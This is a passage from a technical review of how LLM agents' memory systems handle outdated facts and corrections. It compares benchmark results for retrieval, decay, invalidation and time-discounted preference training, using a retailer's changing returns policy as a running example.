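| Memory system | Outdated answers, GPT-4o-mini | Outdated answers, GPT-6 Luna | Outdated answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Facts lost, GPT-6 Luna |
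|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of raw conversations | 57% | 54% | 56% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 87% | 85% | 81% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 87% | 35% | 22% | 8% |
| SimpleMem | 43% | 9% | 6% | 0% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 50% | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| Memory that the model repeatedly condenses | 19% | 4% | 13% | 97% |

In tests of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are newer than any model in the *STALE* test, a better model helped mainly when it wrote the memory. When the model kept its own notes, outdated answers fell from 50 to about 5 per cent. When it only read what a search returned from the raw conversations, they barely fell, because the search often missed the current version. However, the condensed notes lost almost all the facts that had never changed. A retailer's agent with such a memory might get the new returns limit right but forget how to spell suppliers' names.

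These scores come from direct questions. When Zhu and colleagues turned the questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell in the systems they tested. An indirect request gives the search fewer details to match. Most of the wrong replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail, so a reviewer skimming transcripts could easily miss the errors.

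### Seeing both versions and using the old one

A system can check for conflicts when it stores new evidence or wait until somebody asks a question. LightMem checks when it stores evidence, but it rarely updates old records. In the *STALE* scenarios, the old record was among the three closest matches to the newer remark 60.5 per cent of the time, but LightMem classified only 3.3 per cent of those old records as needing an update. Without an update, both the old and new records stayed in the store.

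Models that read the whole history don't seem to settle the conflict before a question comes up either. The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to one part of a text while processing another, in two Qwen3.5 models. Both models gave clear weight to both remarks while processing the question, but little to the old remark while processing the new one. Attention is only a rough guide to how a model reaches its answer, but the pattern fits the idea that models compare old and new evidence when a question prompts them to. This is one reason the researchers propose CUPMEM, which judges old records as new evidence arrives.

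In a few cases, the agent's answer shows that it noticed the change but still accepted the old value. One user met friends two evenings a week until starting night shifts that left only one evening free. When the user made a request that assumed two meetings a week, the agent mentioned the night shifts but accepted the premise. When the user asked about committing to two fixed evenings, the agent used the same memory to warn against it.

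Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an old version more directly in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave a model four numbered statements and told it that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same matter. With the current statement and three unrelated ones, two Qwen models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated value.

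Retrieving more statements also lowered accuracy, even though the current statement was always among them. As the retrieved text grew from about four statements to about 34, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45 to 32 per cent on a short history and from 69 to 58 per cent on a longer one.

The test facts may exaggerate the problem. Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, but the "newer" statement names Thomas Kyd, so a model may prefer the old value because it learned it in training. It would have no such reason to prefer one retailer's 30-day limit. *StaleBench* still found a large effect with real changes. It compared two stores that returned the same top statement for every question, but only one had removed the old versions ranked below it. When the statements showed no dates, removing the old versions alone changed accuracy by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for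 another.

### Correct values that agents ignore

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured what agents do rather than what they say. Their agents worked through linked sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session, the amount changes in a later one, and the agent then has to pay the new amount. Agents without memory almost never succeeded.

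When GPT-4.1 mini used a similarity search, the retrieved records included the latest value in 55 of these tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30, so it ignored a correct value in 45 per cent of them. Old and new values appeared together without dates, and the agent sometimes chose the old one, averaged the two or asked the user. Asking is sensible in that situation, although the benchmark counts it as ignoring the right value. The software that traced the values also missed some that the agent had used in a different format, so the true rate is probably a little lower.

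Agents did better when the memory overwrote old values. Across three models and the three kinds of work, agents succeeded on 30 to 95 per cent of tasks with a changed fact when they used similarity search, 70 to 100 per cent when they used a store that replaces each fact when it changes, and 80 to 100 per cent when they used a summary that a model rewrites after each session. In the pilot, agents that used both the fact store and similarity search did worse than those that used the fact store alone, because the search brought back the old values.

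Mishra and Mishra measured the harm from stale records by adding them to the support agents' memories. At the higher of two rates, 30 per cent, the combined system's success fell by 25 percentage points. The fact store's fell by 20, though this could be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made. An earlier version of the fact store, which picked out facts with fixed text patterns, lost at most 5 points because it rejected many of the outdated records. A language model extracts facts more flexibly, but here it also accepted more bad ones.

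Two newer models took only the support tasks with changed refunds. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75 per cent of them with similarity search and all of them with either the fact store or the summary. Even with full transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the other models. It quoted the right amounts but sometimes asked for a supervisor's confirmation instead of paying, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said.

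The benchmark marks this behavior as a failure, but many retailers would want it from an agent. The behavior also suggests that a careful model might be more willing to act on a correction if the record shows who approved it. This is a guess, because the experiment included no such approvals.

### A false date misleads the larger models most

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, studied which features of a stale record lead a model to follow it. They tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of 150 scenarios. In each scenario, the model chose one of three actions.

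In one set of tasks, the Benefit suite, the model needs a stored fact, such as the user's usual airline, to complete the task. When that fact was out of date, the models followed it in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. They had nothing to compare it with, so we can infer little about their judgement from this. When the memory contained both the old and the correct value, the two smaller models chose the old one half the time and the two larger ones almost never did.

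In the other set, the Safety suite, the prompt also contains the current value from a reliable source. For example, a calendar gives Room B for a meeting, while an old note gives Room A. Without the note, all four models were right at least 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested all 16 combinations of four features of the note: whether it was labelled as a stored note, whether its date was older or newer than the calendar's, whether it claimed an official source, and whether it came first or last. They calculated each feature's effect as the average rate at which models followed the note in the eight combinations with the feature, minus the average in the eight without it.

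| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a plain stale note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the most convincing stale note | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |
| Effect of removing the label | +23 points | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Effect of a newer date | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Effect of an official source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Effect of placing the note first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

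The two larger models ignored a plain stale note but followed one with a false, newer date far more often than the smaller models did. Their reliance on the note jumped once its date was one day newer than the current information, and stayed high as the gap grew. Putting the label back removed the jump. Three Llama models showed a similar pattern, with a newer date adding 6 points for the smallest and 53 and 41 for the larger two. The reversal in the effect of position did not recur with Llama.

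In a separate check, the larger models read the dates correctly. A note written after the calendar entry would normally suggest that the meeting had moved, so these models drew a reasonable conclusion from a false date.

A store can create such false dates if it resets a record's date each time the record is read. The retailer's version 8 is dated 1 September. If an agent reads the 30-day record on 2 September and the store changes the record's date to that day, the record looks one day newer than the policy that replaced it, and a model comparing the two dates could therefore prefer it. The store should instead show the agent the date when the record was last verified.

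Accurate dates had the opposite effect. In a further test, Hu and Ramachandran presented the old and current values together, first without details and then with the true source and date of each.

| Share of correct actions | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values, no details | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both values, with source and date | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
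| Old value removed | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Just telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some cases made them follow the stale note more often. That instruction also depends on the dates being right.

All the models in this study are small, and larger ones may weigh conflicting signs differently. The "calendar" was text in the prompt, so the models could not look anything up. The failure also occurs outside memory. When researchers presented the same wrong information as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller models followed it more often, and the largest showed no clear difference. A retailer that moved its corrections from a memory store into a reference document would therefore still have to keep them current.

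Removing the old value worked best at every size, but the researchers already knew which value was out of date. A memory store in real use has to identify the outdated value before removing it.

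## Experiments on rules for forgetting and invalidating memories

A memory store in use has no list of its outdated records, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to remove or rank lower. The rule can use a record's age, how often the agent retrieves it, how well tasks went when the agent used it, or new evidence that contradicts it. Several groups tested such rules in 2025 and 2026, all on agent memory in general. The stored records were agents' past runs, simulated conversations or generated facts, and no real reviewer had corrected any of them. In some of the tests, no stored record ever became false, so those tests can't show whether a rule finds stale records.

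### Strict and loose admission

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) studied three agents that learn from their own past work. Each agent stores its past tasks along with what it did, and retrieves the ones most similar to a new task as worked examples. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one plans a car's path for the next three seconds (2,000 tasks), and one identifies types of network attack (1,200 tasks). All three ran on GPT-4o-mini.

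Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more. The strictest rule kept a run only if it matched the known right answer or, for the car, came close enough to the true path. The researchers call this "human evaluation", but no people took part. They used the answer key to simulate a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
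|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add runs that match the answer key | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing new. The quality of the records mattered more than their number. In the driving test, the agent stored almost the same number of runs whether the language model or the answer key was used to select them, but the success rates differed by 14 percentage points.

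When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents usually produced output that resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was right. A wrong run could therefore lead to another, which might be stored as a further example. To measure how errors spread, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with the true ones. When the agent stored every run, or every run that the language model approved, it fell further behind this error-free version as the test went on. With strict admission, the agent closed the gap and moved slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

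This kind of copying would make a correction harder to retire. Between March and August, the retailer's agent correctly tells many marketplace customers that they have 30 days. If the memory store keeps those conversations as examples of good work, they will still lead the agent to answer 30 days in September, even after someone withdraws the correction. Strict rules for admitting examples wouldn't prevent this, because every answer was right when the memory store admitted it.

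### Deletion by use and by past results

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting records, neither of which uses age. The first, which they call periodical deletion, is based on recent retrievals. The hospital agent deleted any record it hadn't retrieved during the last 200 tasks, and the other two agents deleted records they had retrieved no more than once in 300 tasks. Once an agent has used a record about five times, the second rule deletes it if those tasks went badly on average.

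A third version combines the first two. Its printed formula deletes a record only if the record fails both tests. However, its stores ended up smaller than those of either other version, which is consistent with deleting records that fail either test. The table shows the results under strict admission, with final record counts in brackets.

| Rule for deleting records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
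|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Little recent use | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor past results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting rarely used records shrank the stores by 60 to 83 per cent and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Deleting records with poor results saved less space but raised accuracy by about four points for two of the agents. The driving agent's gain of 0.9 points could be due to chance.

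Many of the records with poor results looked relevant but were not. In the hospital test, the deleted records matched the agent's tasks about as closely as the surviving ones did, but the agent's output resembled them much less.

Deletion by results needs a reliable judge. When a language model replaced the answer key, this rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent and the driving agent's from 37.0 to 34.0. The judge had apparently marked good work as bad, so the rule removed useful examples. Deletion by use removes records without a judge, and it lowered each agent's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

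### Retrieval, success and usefulness

A high retrieval count shows that many questions resemble a record, but not that the record improved any answers. Past task results measure usefulness better, but they also depend on the difficulty of the task and the other records retrieved. The hospital agent retrieves four records at a time, and the task's result counts towards each record's average.

For example, suppose the retailer's agent handles 50 per cent of cross-border returns correctly without a certain correction and 65 per cent with it. A rule that deletes records with a success rate of 70 per cent or less would remove this correction, although it raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. The same rule would indefinitely keep a correction that applies to easy questions, which the agent answers correctly 95 per cent of the time with or without it.

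Measuring what a correction contributes requires comparing similar tasks with and without it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this by replaying old failures with a rule removed. A retailer could do it continuously by withholding a correction from a random sample of conversations, but it would have to test the refund ban on simulated or past cases.

### A change in tasks but not in answers

Xiong and colleagues also tested how the hospital and driving agents handled abrupt changes in the kind of work. They sorted the tasks into three groups by similarity and gave the agents one group after another. Performance generally stayed close to the level without these changes. For the hospital agent, the combined rule did better than deletion by results alone, which suggests that removing unused examples helped when the work changed.

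But the test changed only the order of the tasks. Their right answers stayed the same, so no stored run became wrong. The test resembles a retailer's customers switching from questions about Christmas gifts to questions about garden furniture, rather than the retailer replacing version 7 of its policy.

Deletion by results averages over a record's whole history, which could be a weakness after a real change. As in Brady's Springdrift, a long run of past successes would delay the removal of a record that has stopped working, unless the rule discounted old results.

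### FadeMem's decay formula

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, describe a memory system in which each record has a strength that falls with age:

strength at age t = initial strength × exp(−λ × t^β)

Here t is in days, and the formula is a Weibull curve with shape β (beta). FadeMem sets β to 0.8 for records in its long-term layer and 1.2 for those in its short-term layer. The rate λ (lambda) is 0.1 for a record with zero importance and falls as importance rises. Importance combines how relevant a record is to recent conversation, how often the agent has retrieved it lately, and how new it is. Records move to the long-term layer when their importance is at least 0.7 and move back when it drops below 0.3.

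At an importance of zero, the half-life is 5 days in the short-term layer and about 11 days in the long-term layer. The 11-day figure is a lower limit, because a record needs some importance to stay in the long-term layer. After 30 days, an unimportant short-term record has about 0.3 per cent of its original strength. Each retrieval restores some strength, and the software deletes records that become too weak or go unused for too long.

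None of these inputs depends on whether a record is true, so frequent use would keep the 30-day correction strong after version 8 takes effect. FadeMem handles contradictions in a separate step. When a new record arrives, a language model compares it with similar ones, and if two contradict each other, the software weakens the older one.

The size of that reduction depends on the time between the two records. Suppose the settings weaken a contradicted record by 90 per cent if it is at least 90 days older than the new one. When a reviewer enters the 21-day limit on 1 September, the 30-day record from March loses 90 per cent of its strength. But if a second reviewer had entered the 30-day limit again on 25 August, the August record would lose only 16 per cent, although version 8 contradicts both records equally.

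### What FadeMem gained, and from which part

Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem on 30 days of simulated conversations that included changes and contradictions. It kept 82.1 per cent of critical facts, such as users' preferences, while using 55 per cent of the storage. The best competing system, mem0, kept 78.4 per cent and used all of the storage. The retention figures measure how many critical facts each system kept, so they are weak evidence of how many outdated facts it dropped.

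The researchers also planted 4,075 conflicts. FadeMem chose the right way to handle 87.1 per cent of updates and 66.2 per cent of contradictions, compared with 84.7 and 62.3 per cent for mem0. On LoCoMo, a separate benchmark of long conversations, FadeMem scored 29.4 out of 100 on questions that combine several facts, compared with 28.4 for mem0, and again used 45 per cent less storage.

The saving in space is clear, but the experiments don't show that decay improved the answers. On LoCoMo, the score fell from 29.4 to 13.6 without the step that merges related records, to 19.5 without the two layers and to 22.9 without conflict handling. The researchers don't report a test with only decay switched off. Removing the layers comes closest, but it also changes how the system organises its records.

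### Random removal against priority decay

In *Forgetful but Faithful*, Alqithami (2025) compared rules for choosing what agents forget when their memories are full. In each simulation, 15 agents held conversations, planned projects and dealt with crises over several sessions. Memory limits ranged from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and a rule removed records whenever a memory exceeded its limit. One rule, priority decay, removes the records with the lowest estimated usefulness for their length. The estimate rises with use and relevance to current goals and falls with age. Another rule removes records at random. A hybrid rule first removes the stalest records, then summarises repetitive ones and removes those with low priority.

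| Measure | Weight in total | Random | Oldest first | Priority decay | Least recently used first | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of conversation | 25% | 0.667 | 0.529 | 0.604 | 0.501 | 0.590 |
| Goals completed | 25% | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Accuracy about people | 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Privacy | 15% | 0.722 | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.780 | 0.768 |
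| Cost efficiency | 15% | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.730 |
| Total | | 0.635 | 0.602 | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.589 |

The abstract instead names the hybrid as the best rule, with a total of about 0.911, which doesn't match these detailed results.

Alqithami offers three reasons why random removal succeeded. First, random removal needs very little computation. Second, the measure of accuracy about people counts only the statements an agent makes, so a cautious agent can get a perfect score. Third, random removal may stop an agent from repeatedly retrieving the same stale or contradictory fragments. The third reason would be the most relevant to corrections, but no experiment in the study isolates that effect.

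Cost accounts for about half of random removal's lead over priority decay, and coherence for nearly all the rest. Random removal would still come first if cost were left out of the total. Alqithami reports that priority decay and the hybrid rule rise when task completion counts for more. The table's averages alone don't support this, because random removal also completed the most goals and trails those two rules only on privacy. Alqithami also tried a different measure of accuracy about people, and using it could change the order.

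The simulation may not have depended much on memory. Increasing the memory limit sixteenfold had no significant effect on any of the five measures, and agents completed fewer than 8 per cent of goals under every rule. If how much an agent remembers hardly matters, what it remembers is unlikely to matter much either. Many of the facts about people stayed the same throughout, so the study mainly tests forgetting as a way to save space.

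Removing the least recently used record first is the best rule if a record's usefulness fades exponentially with time since its last use. In these simulations, that rule scored lowest on coherence and completed goals, so the usefulness of the agents' memories probably didn't fade that way.

### Different decay rates for different kinds of fact

Western scrub jays bury both worms and peanuts. They dig up the worms first if they return soon, but go for the peanuts once the worms would have rotted. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, built a memory system on the same idea. A language model gives each new record a perishability π (pi), between 0 and 1, and a useful lifetime τ (tau). The system then calculates

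usefulness = initial value × exp(−π × age / τ)

The half-life is about 0.69 × τ / π, where τ is a fact's lifetime and π is its perishability. A fact with a perishability of 0.9 and a lifetime of one session loses half its usefulness in less than a session. A fact with a perishability of 0.05 and a lifetime of 100 sessions takes nearly 1,400 sessions to do so.

Decay in this system mainly affects ranking. Usefulness is one of four terms in the search score, along with similarity to the question, similarity to the current task, and links to other records. At the end of a session, the system also deletes records with low usefulness, unless they have strong links to other records.

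The researchers tested it with 1,320 questions about generated facts, ranging from a person's location that day to her occupation. They asked the questions after gaps of zero to 60 sessions. With a few exceptions, the kind of fact and the length of the gap alone determined whether the fact was still valid. The test design therefore made age a reliable clue to validity, which should favour a system based on decay.

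Decay made little difference to accuracy. With decay, 37.1 per cent of answers were both factually right and right about whether the fact was still valid, compared with 35.8 per cent without it. Measured separately, 39.8 per cent of answers were factually right with decay and 39.1 per cent without, while 82.3 per cent were right about validity in both cases. In another system, a single decay rate for all facts raised the share of answers that were right on both counts only from 37.0 to 37.5 per cent.

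### The generalisation measure

Bhandari and colleagues base their case for decay on a different measure, which they call the generalisation gap. It compares accuracy after 8 to 12 sessions with accuracy after 3 to 5 and after 20 to 25. They treat the middle gap as unseen, meaning that nobody may use it to tune a system. The formula is

accuracy after 3–5 sessions + accuracy after 20–25 sessions − 2 × accuracy after 8–12 sessions

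Removing decay cut this measure from 10.8 to 1.9 points. The researchers interpret a high value as a sign that accuracy holds up at the unseen gap, but under the printed formula a high value means that accuracy drops there. If accuracy is 40 per cent at the two outer gaps and 35 per cent at the middle one, the measure is +10. If accuracy at the middle gap rises to 45 per cent, the measure is −10. Either the printed formula has the wrong sign, or the system with decay did worse at the unseen gap.

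The difference could also be noise. The researchers ran each version once and reported no margin of error. With 240 to 300 questions at each gap and accuracy near 37 per cent, chance could easily move the measure by 7 or 8 points. Systems that can't have learned anything about ageing also scored well. Random answers scored 7.1 points, and a language model without access to the stored facts scored 18.1, the highest of all. The drop from 10.8 to 1.9 is therefore weak evidence that decay helped.

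### Decay when a new fact replaces an old one

The same study has a test closer to the retailer's problem, in which later statements replace earlier ones. On questions about a single fact, the scrub-jay system scored 7.6 out of 100, while a plain similarity search scored 22.4. On questions that combine several facts, the scores were 0.4 and 5.4. Bhandari and colleagues say the scrub-jay system scored low because decay hid records that the task required, but they didn't repeat this test with decay switched off, and other parts of the system may have contributed. Mem0, which doesn't use their formula, scored only 1.7 on the single-fact questions.

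The system can also revise old records when new information arrives. A language model turns the new statement into changes to value, perishability and lifetime, and the software applies these changes to every sufficiently similar record, in proportion to its similarity. At the retailer, news of the 21-day limit could correctly weaken the marketplace record, but it could also weaken the record of the returns limit for the retailer's own goods, which is worded almost the same way and is still correct. The software can use similarity to find records to check, but not to determine which of them the new statement contradicts.

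Mistakes in judging perishability could be more serious. The researchers warn that the system might silently drop medical, financial or safety information it has wrongly labelled as short-lived. They recommend setting an explicit retention policy for such records instead of deleting them based on the label alone. When the language model gives no usable answer, the software falls back on keywords, and "immediate" marks a record as highly perishable. A ban that begins "With immediate effect, never refund a purchase to a different card" could therefore get the label for the fastest-fading records.

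### Revision when new evidence arrives

*STALE* presents CUPMEM, a prototype that re-evaluates old records as new evidence arrives. One part organises what the system has learned into a structured account of the user's current situation. The other searches for older beliefs that a change could affect, including beliefs about a different subject.

This design follows from the researchers' model of memory, in which a user's situation consists of attributes such as health, location and means of travel, and each remark is partial evidence about some of them. In the example of the cyclist with a broken leg, a search for text similar to the injury remark might miss the record that the user cycles, so the system has to consider what the injury rules out.

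A truth maintenance system does something similar by following recorded links between beliefs. But nobody has recorded a link between the leg and the bicycle, so this system has to infer it from general knowledge. It can therefore find dependencies that a reviewer forgot to enter, but the inference can be wrong or only temporarily right. This is another reason to suspend an old record rather than delete it.

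The rules in this section would treat the retailer's 30-day correction quite differently on 1 September.

| Rule | If news of version 8 reaches the store | If no news arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after little recent use | Keeps the correction, because agents retrieve it daily | Keeps it for the same reason |
| Delete after poor results | Keeps it until enough failures come to light | Keeps it until enough failures come to light |
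| FadeMem | Weakens it if the model recognises the contradiction | Keeps it strong, because agents retrieve it daily |
| Scrub-jay system | Weakens it, possibly along with similar but valid records | Lets it fade at the rate set in March |
| CUPMEM | Revises it if the system recognises what the news implies | Has no new evidence to act on |

Only the scrub-jay system would lower its confidence in the correction without news or reported failures. Whether this helps depends on the decay rate it set in March. If it classed the limit as stable knowledge, its confidence would hardly have dropped by September. A faster rate would also have lowered its confidence in June, when the correction was still right.

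### Decay and invalidation on the same changing facts

None of these studies compared decay with invalidation on the same changing facts while keeping the rest of the system constant. Xiong and colleagues compared deleting memories based on use with deleting them based on results, but the right answers never changed. Wei and colleagues used simulated conversations that contained contradictions, and FadeMem responds to both age and contradictions, but they removed its parts only on a different benchmark and never removed decay alone. Only Bhandari and colleagues switched off decay by itself, and they did so in a test where age almost completely determined whether a fact was valid.

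A direct comparison would use the same model, store and search method throughout, and switch decay and invalidation on and off separately. Some facts would change with a notice that reaches the store, some would change without one, and others would stay true for a long time. The comparison would need to count outdated answers and lost valid facts separately. Otherwise, a rule that forgets most facts could look like one that targets only those that have changed.

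## Experiments on corrections trained into model weights

The memory systems in the previous experiments kept each memory as a separate record, so a rule could rank it lower or delete it. A company can instead train corrections into the model's weights, and the agent then gives the corrected answer without looking anything up. But training spreads each change over many weights that also store other knowledge. If the retailer had trained the 30-day limit into its agent in March, it would have no entry to inspect, date or switch off in September. The retailer could keep a dated list of its training examples, but deleting one wouldn't change the model until the next round of training.

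Most of the evidence on corrections trained into model weights is indirect. Only one study, on robot learning, used corrections that people made during deployment. The other experiments used film ratings, simulated preferences or facts from public data sets.

### Replay and the choice of what to keep

Continual learning means training a model on new data in successive rounds instead of starting from scratch. Its main problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training changes weights that earlier knowledge relied on, so the model gets worse at things it used to do well. Replay reduces forgetting by storing old examples and mixing them into each new round.

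*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) included a replay method called CLEAR in a test of repeated corrections to a small question-answering model. CLEAR preserved the model's old knowledge but taught it little of the new. After the whole series, it scored 0.99 out of 1 on questions outside the corrections but only 0.27 on the corrected ones.

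The stored examples also need upkeep. If the 30-day example stays among them after version 8 takes effect, each round of training teaches the model the old limit again. But an example can have a date and a source, so the retailer could find and remove it before the next round.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) studied which examples to keep when storage is limited. In its system, Sirius, a person watches a robot arm and takes over when it seems about to fail. These interventions receive half the total weight in training, however rare they are. If they make up 10 per cent of the recorded steps, each of those steps counts five times as much as it otherwise would. The 15 robot actions before each takeover, about two seconds' worth, receive no weight, because the person's decision to step in suggests that the robot was already going wrong.

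By the third round of two simulated assembly tasks, the robot's memory held more than 3,000 runs of one task and 1,600 of the other. The researchers capped the memory at 500 runs and compared five rules for which runs to discard first: those with the fewest interventions, those with the most, the oldest, the newest, or random runs. Only discarding the runs with the fewest interventions matched or beat training on all the runs, and it halved the training needed to reach 90 per cent success. Liu and colleagues suggest that valuable examples can arrive at any point in a deployment, which would explain why discarding by age did worse.

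But the tasks never changed, so no intervention became outdated, and only one person supervised each task. Sirius therefore provides evidence about saving space but doesn't test how to find stale corrections. Its weighting could even make a stale correction more harmful. At the retailer, the conversations in which the reviewer changed 14 days to 30 would be among the last removed from memory and would get the most weight in training, even after version 8.

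### A loss that discounts older judgements

Developers often train models on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO gives a choice from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for preferences that change, non-stationary DPO, which uses the date of each choice.

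They start from a reward r(x, a, t), which measures how good people at time t consider response a to prompt x. The probability that they prefer a to another response a′ at that time is

σ( r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t) )

where σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The method doesn't assume that rewards change in any particular way.

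The trained model only has to match the rewards at the present time, T. As in ordinary DPO, no separate model calculates them. Instead, training computes a margin for each choice from the model's own probabilities:

h = τ × [ log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − log( π(a′|x) / π₀(a′|x) ) ]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability before this training began, and τ (tau) controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The margin grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. Training then minimises

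loss = − Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

where the sum covers all the choices and t is the date of each. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and weights old choices as discounted bandits weight old rewards. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

With γ at 0.95, a choice loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. Suppose that 50 steps ago 90 reviewers preferred "30 days" to "21 days", and that 10 reviewers have just preferred "21 days". Ordinary DPO would learn a 10 per cent probability that 21 days is the better answer. With the discount, the 90 old choices have a combined weight of about 7, against 10 for the new ones, and the probability rises to 59 per cent. The model would favour the correct limit only slightly, whereas replacing a record in a memory store would remove the old limit at once.

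Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the trained model loses, for a simplified class of models. They set γ to 1 − √(B / (dT)), where B is the largest total change in preferences and d is the number of parameters. A larger B requires faster discounting, and the designer has to know B in advance. The limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of choices, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods for fixed rewards achieve n^(−1/2), where halving it takes four times as much.

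### Results with and without drift

In a synthetic test, preferences stayed the same for 33 time steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed the same again. Ordinary DPO did worst. Discounting older choices and using a fixed window of recent ones reached about the same accuracy, but discounting needed fewer training steps. Its accuracy stayed above 80 per cent for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97. Factors closer to 1 gave results similar to ordinary DPO, while low factors slowed training because only the most recent choices still counted.

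The researchers then trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on choices with simulated dates. In some tests, one scoring model picked the preferred responses up to a set date and a different one picked them afterwards. In others, the preferences shifted gradually, either from the opinions of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, or between helpful and safe responses.

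| Change in preferences | Accuracy of discounting compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Sudden, recent and affecting most choices | Up to 20 points higher |
| Gradual, between helpfulness and safety | More than 10 points higher |
| Gradual, between two countries | Above 60%, compared with about 55% |
| Sudden, affecting 70% of choices or fewer | About the same |
| None | About the same |

In the test with countries, adding the time step to each prompt made little difference, although it could have let an ordinary model learn when each preference applied.

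None of these tests included people who changed their minds, so they don't show how well the method would follow real changes. In the tests with a sudden shift between helpfulness and safety, the researchers also used the known date of the shift to calculate the discount factor. A company would seldom know that date, and if it did, it could relabel or drop the older choices instead.

### Koren's Netflix ratings

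*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) found that giving older ratings less weight made predictions worse. Recommender systems at the time commonly favoured recent activity, as the blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) noted. The paper used more than 100 million dated ratings that about 480,000 Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films over six years, and each customer's test ratings came later than the ratings used for training. Koren tried many exponential decay rates on two kinds of model. Predictions improved as he slowed the decay and were best with no decay.

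Customers' tastes changed over the years, but many of their old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped show which films appealed to the same people. Discounting the old ratings lost this information along with the outdated opinions.

Koren instead kept every rating at full weight and modelled the changes. His simplest model adds up averages. If films average 3.7 stars, *Titanic* scores 0.5 above average and a customer called Joe rates 0.3 below it, the model predicts 3.9 stars. The time-aware version lets the last two numbers vary. A film's popularity can change every ten weeks or so, and Joe's strictness on day t is

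b + α × dev(t) + bₜ

where b is his usual strictness, α × dev(t) is a gradual trend over the years, and bₜ applies to that day only. If Joe rates everything highly one evening because he is in a good mood, bₜ absorbs the effect and leaves his long-term profile alone. For future days, the model sets bₜ to zero.

Modelling changes in films' popularity lowered the typical error from 0.980 to 0.977 stars. Modelling changes in customers' rating habits as well lowered it to 0.956. This model ignored individual taste in films, but its error was close to the 0.951 of Netflix's own system. In a second model, which compares films that the same customer rated, accounting for time lowered the error from about 0.900 to 0.889.

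The second model does use decay when it predicts ratings. The further apart in time Joe rated two films, the less one rating affects the prediction for the other. But in training, errors on old ratings count as much as errors on new ones. If many customers gave two war films the same rating within one week in 2001, that is still evidence that the films are alike, even if those customers now prefer comedies.

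### When old judgements are still useful

Discounting old data mostly removed errors in the hardest tests by Son and colleagues, because the old choices directly contradicted the new ones. Netflix's old ratings were still largely informative, so discounting them mostly meant losing useful evidence.

The amount of data also differed. One of the Llama 2 tests used 10,000 choices, all about a single set of preferences. With γ at 0.95, they carried the same total weight as about 2,000 recent choices. That may still have been enough, which would explain why discounting did no harm when the preferences didn't change. The average Netflix customer gave only 208 ratings, and a similar discount would leave the equivalent of about 42.

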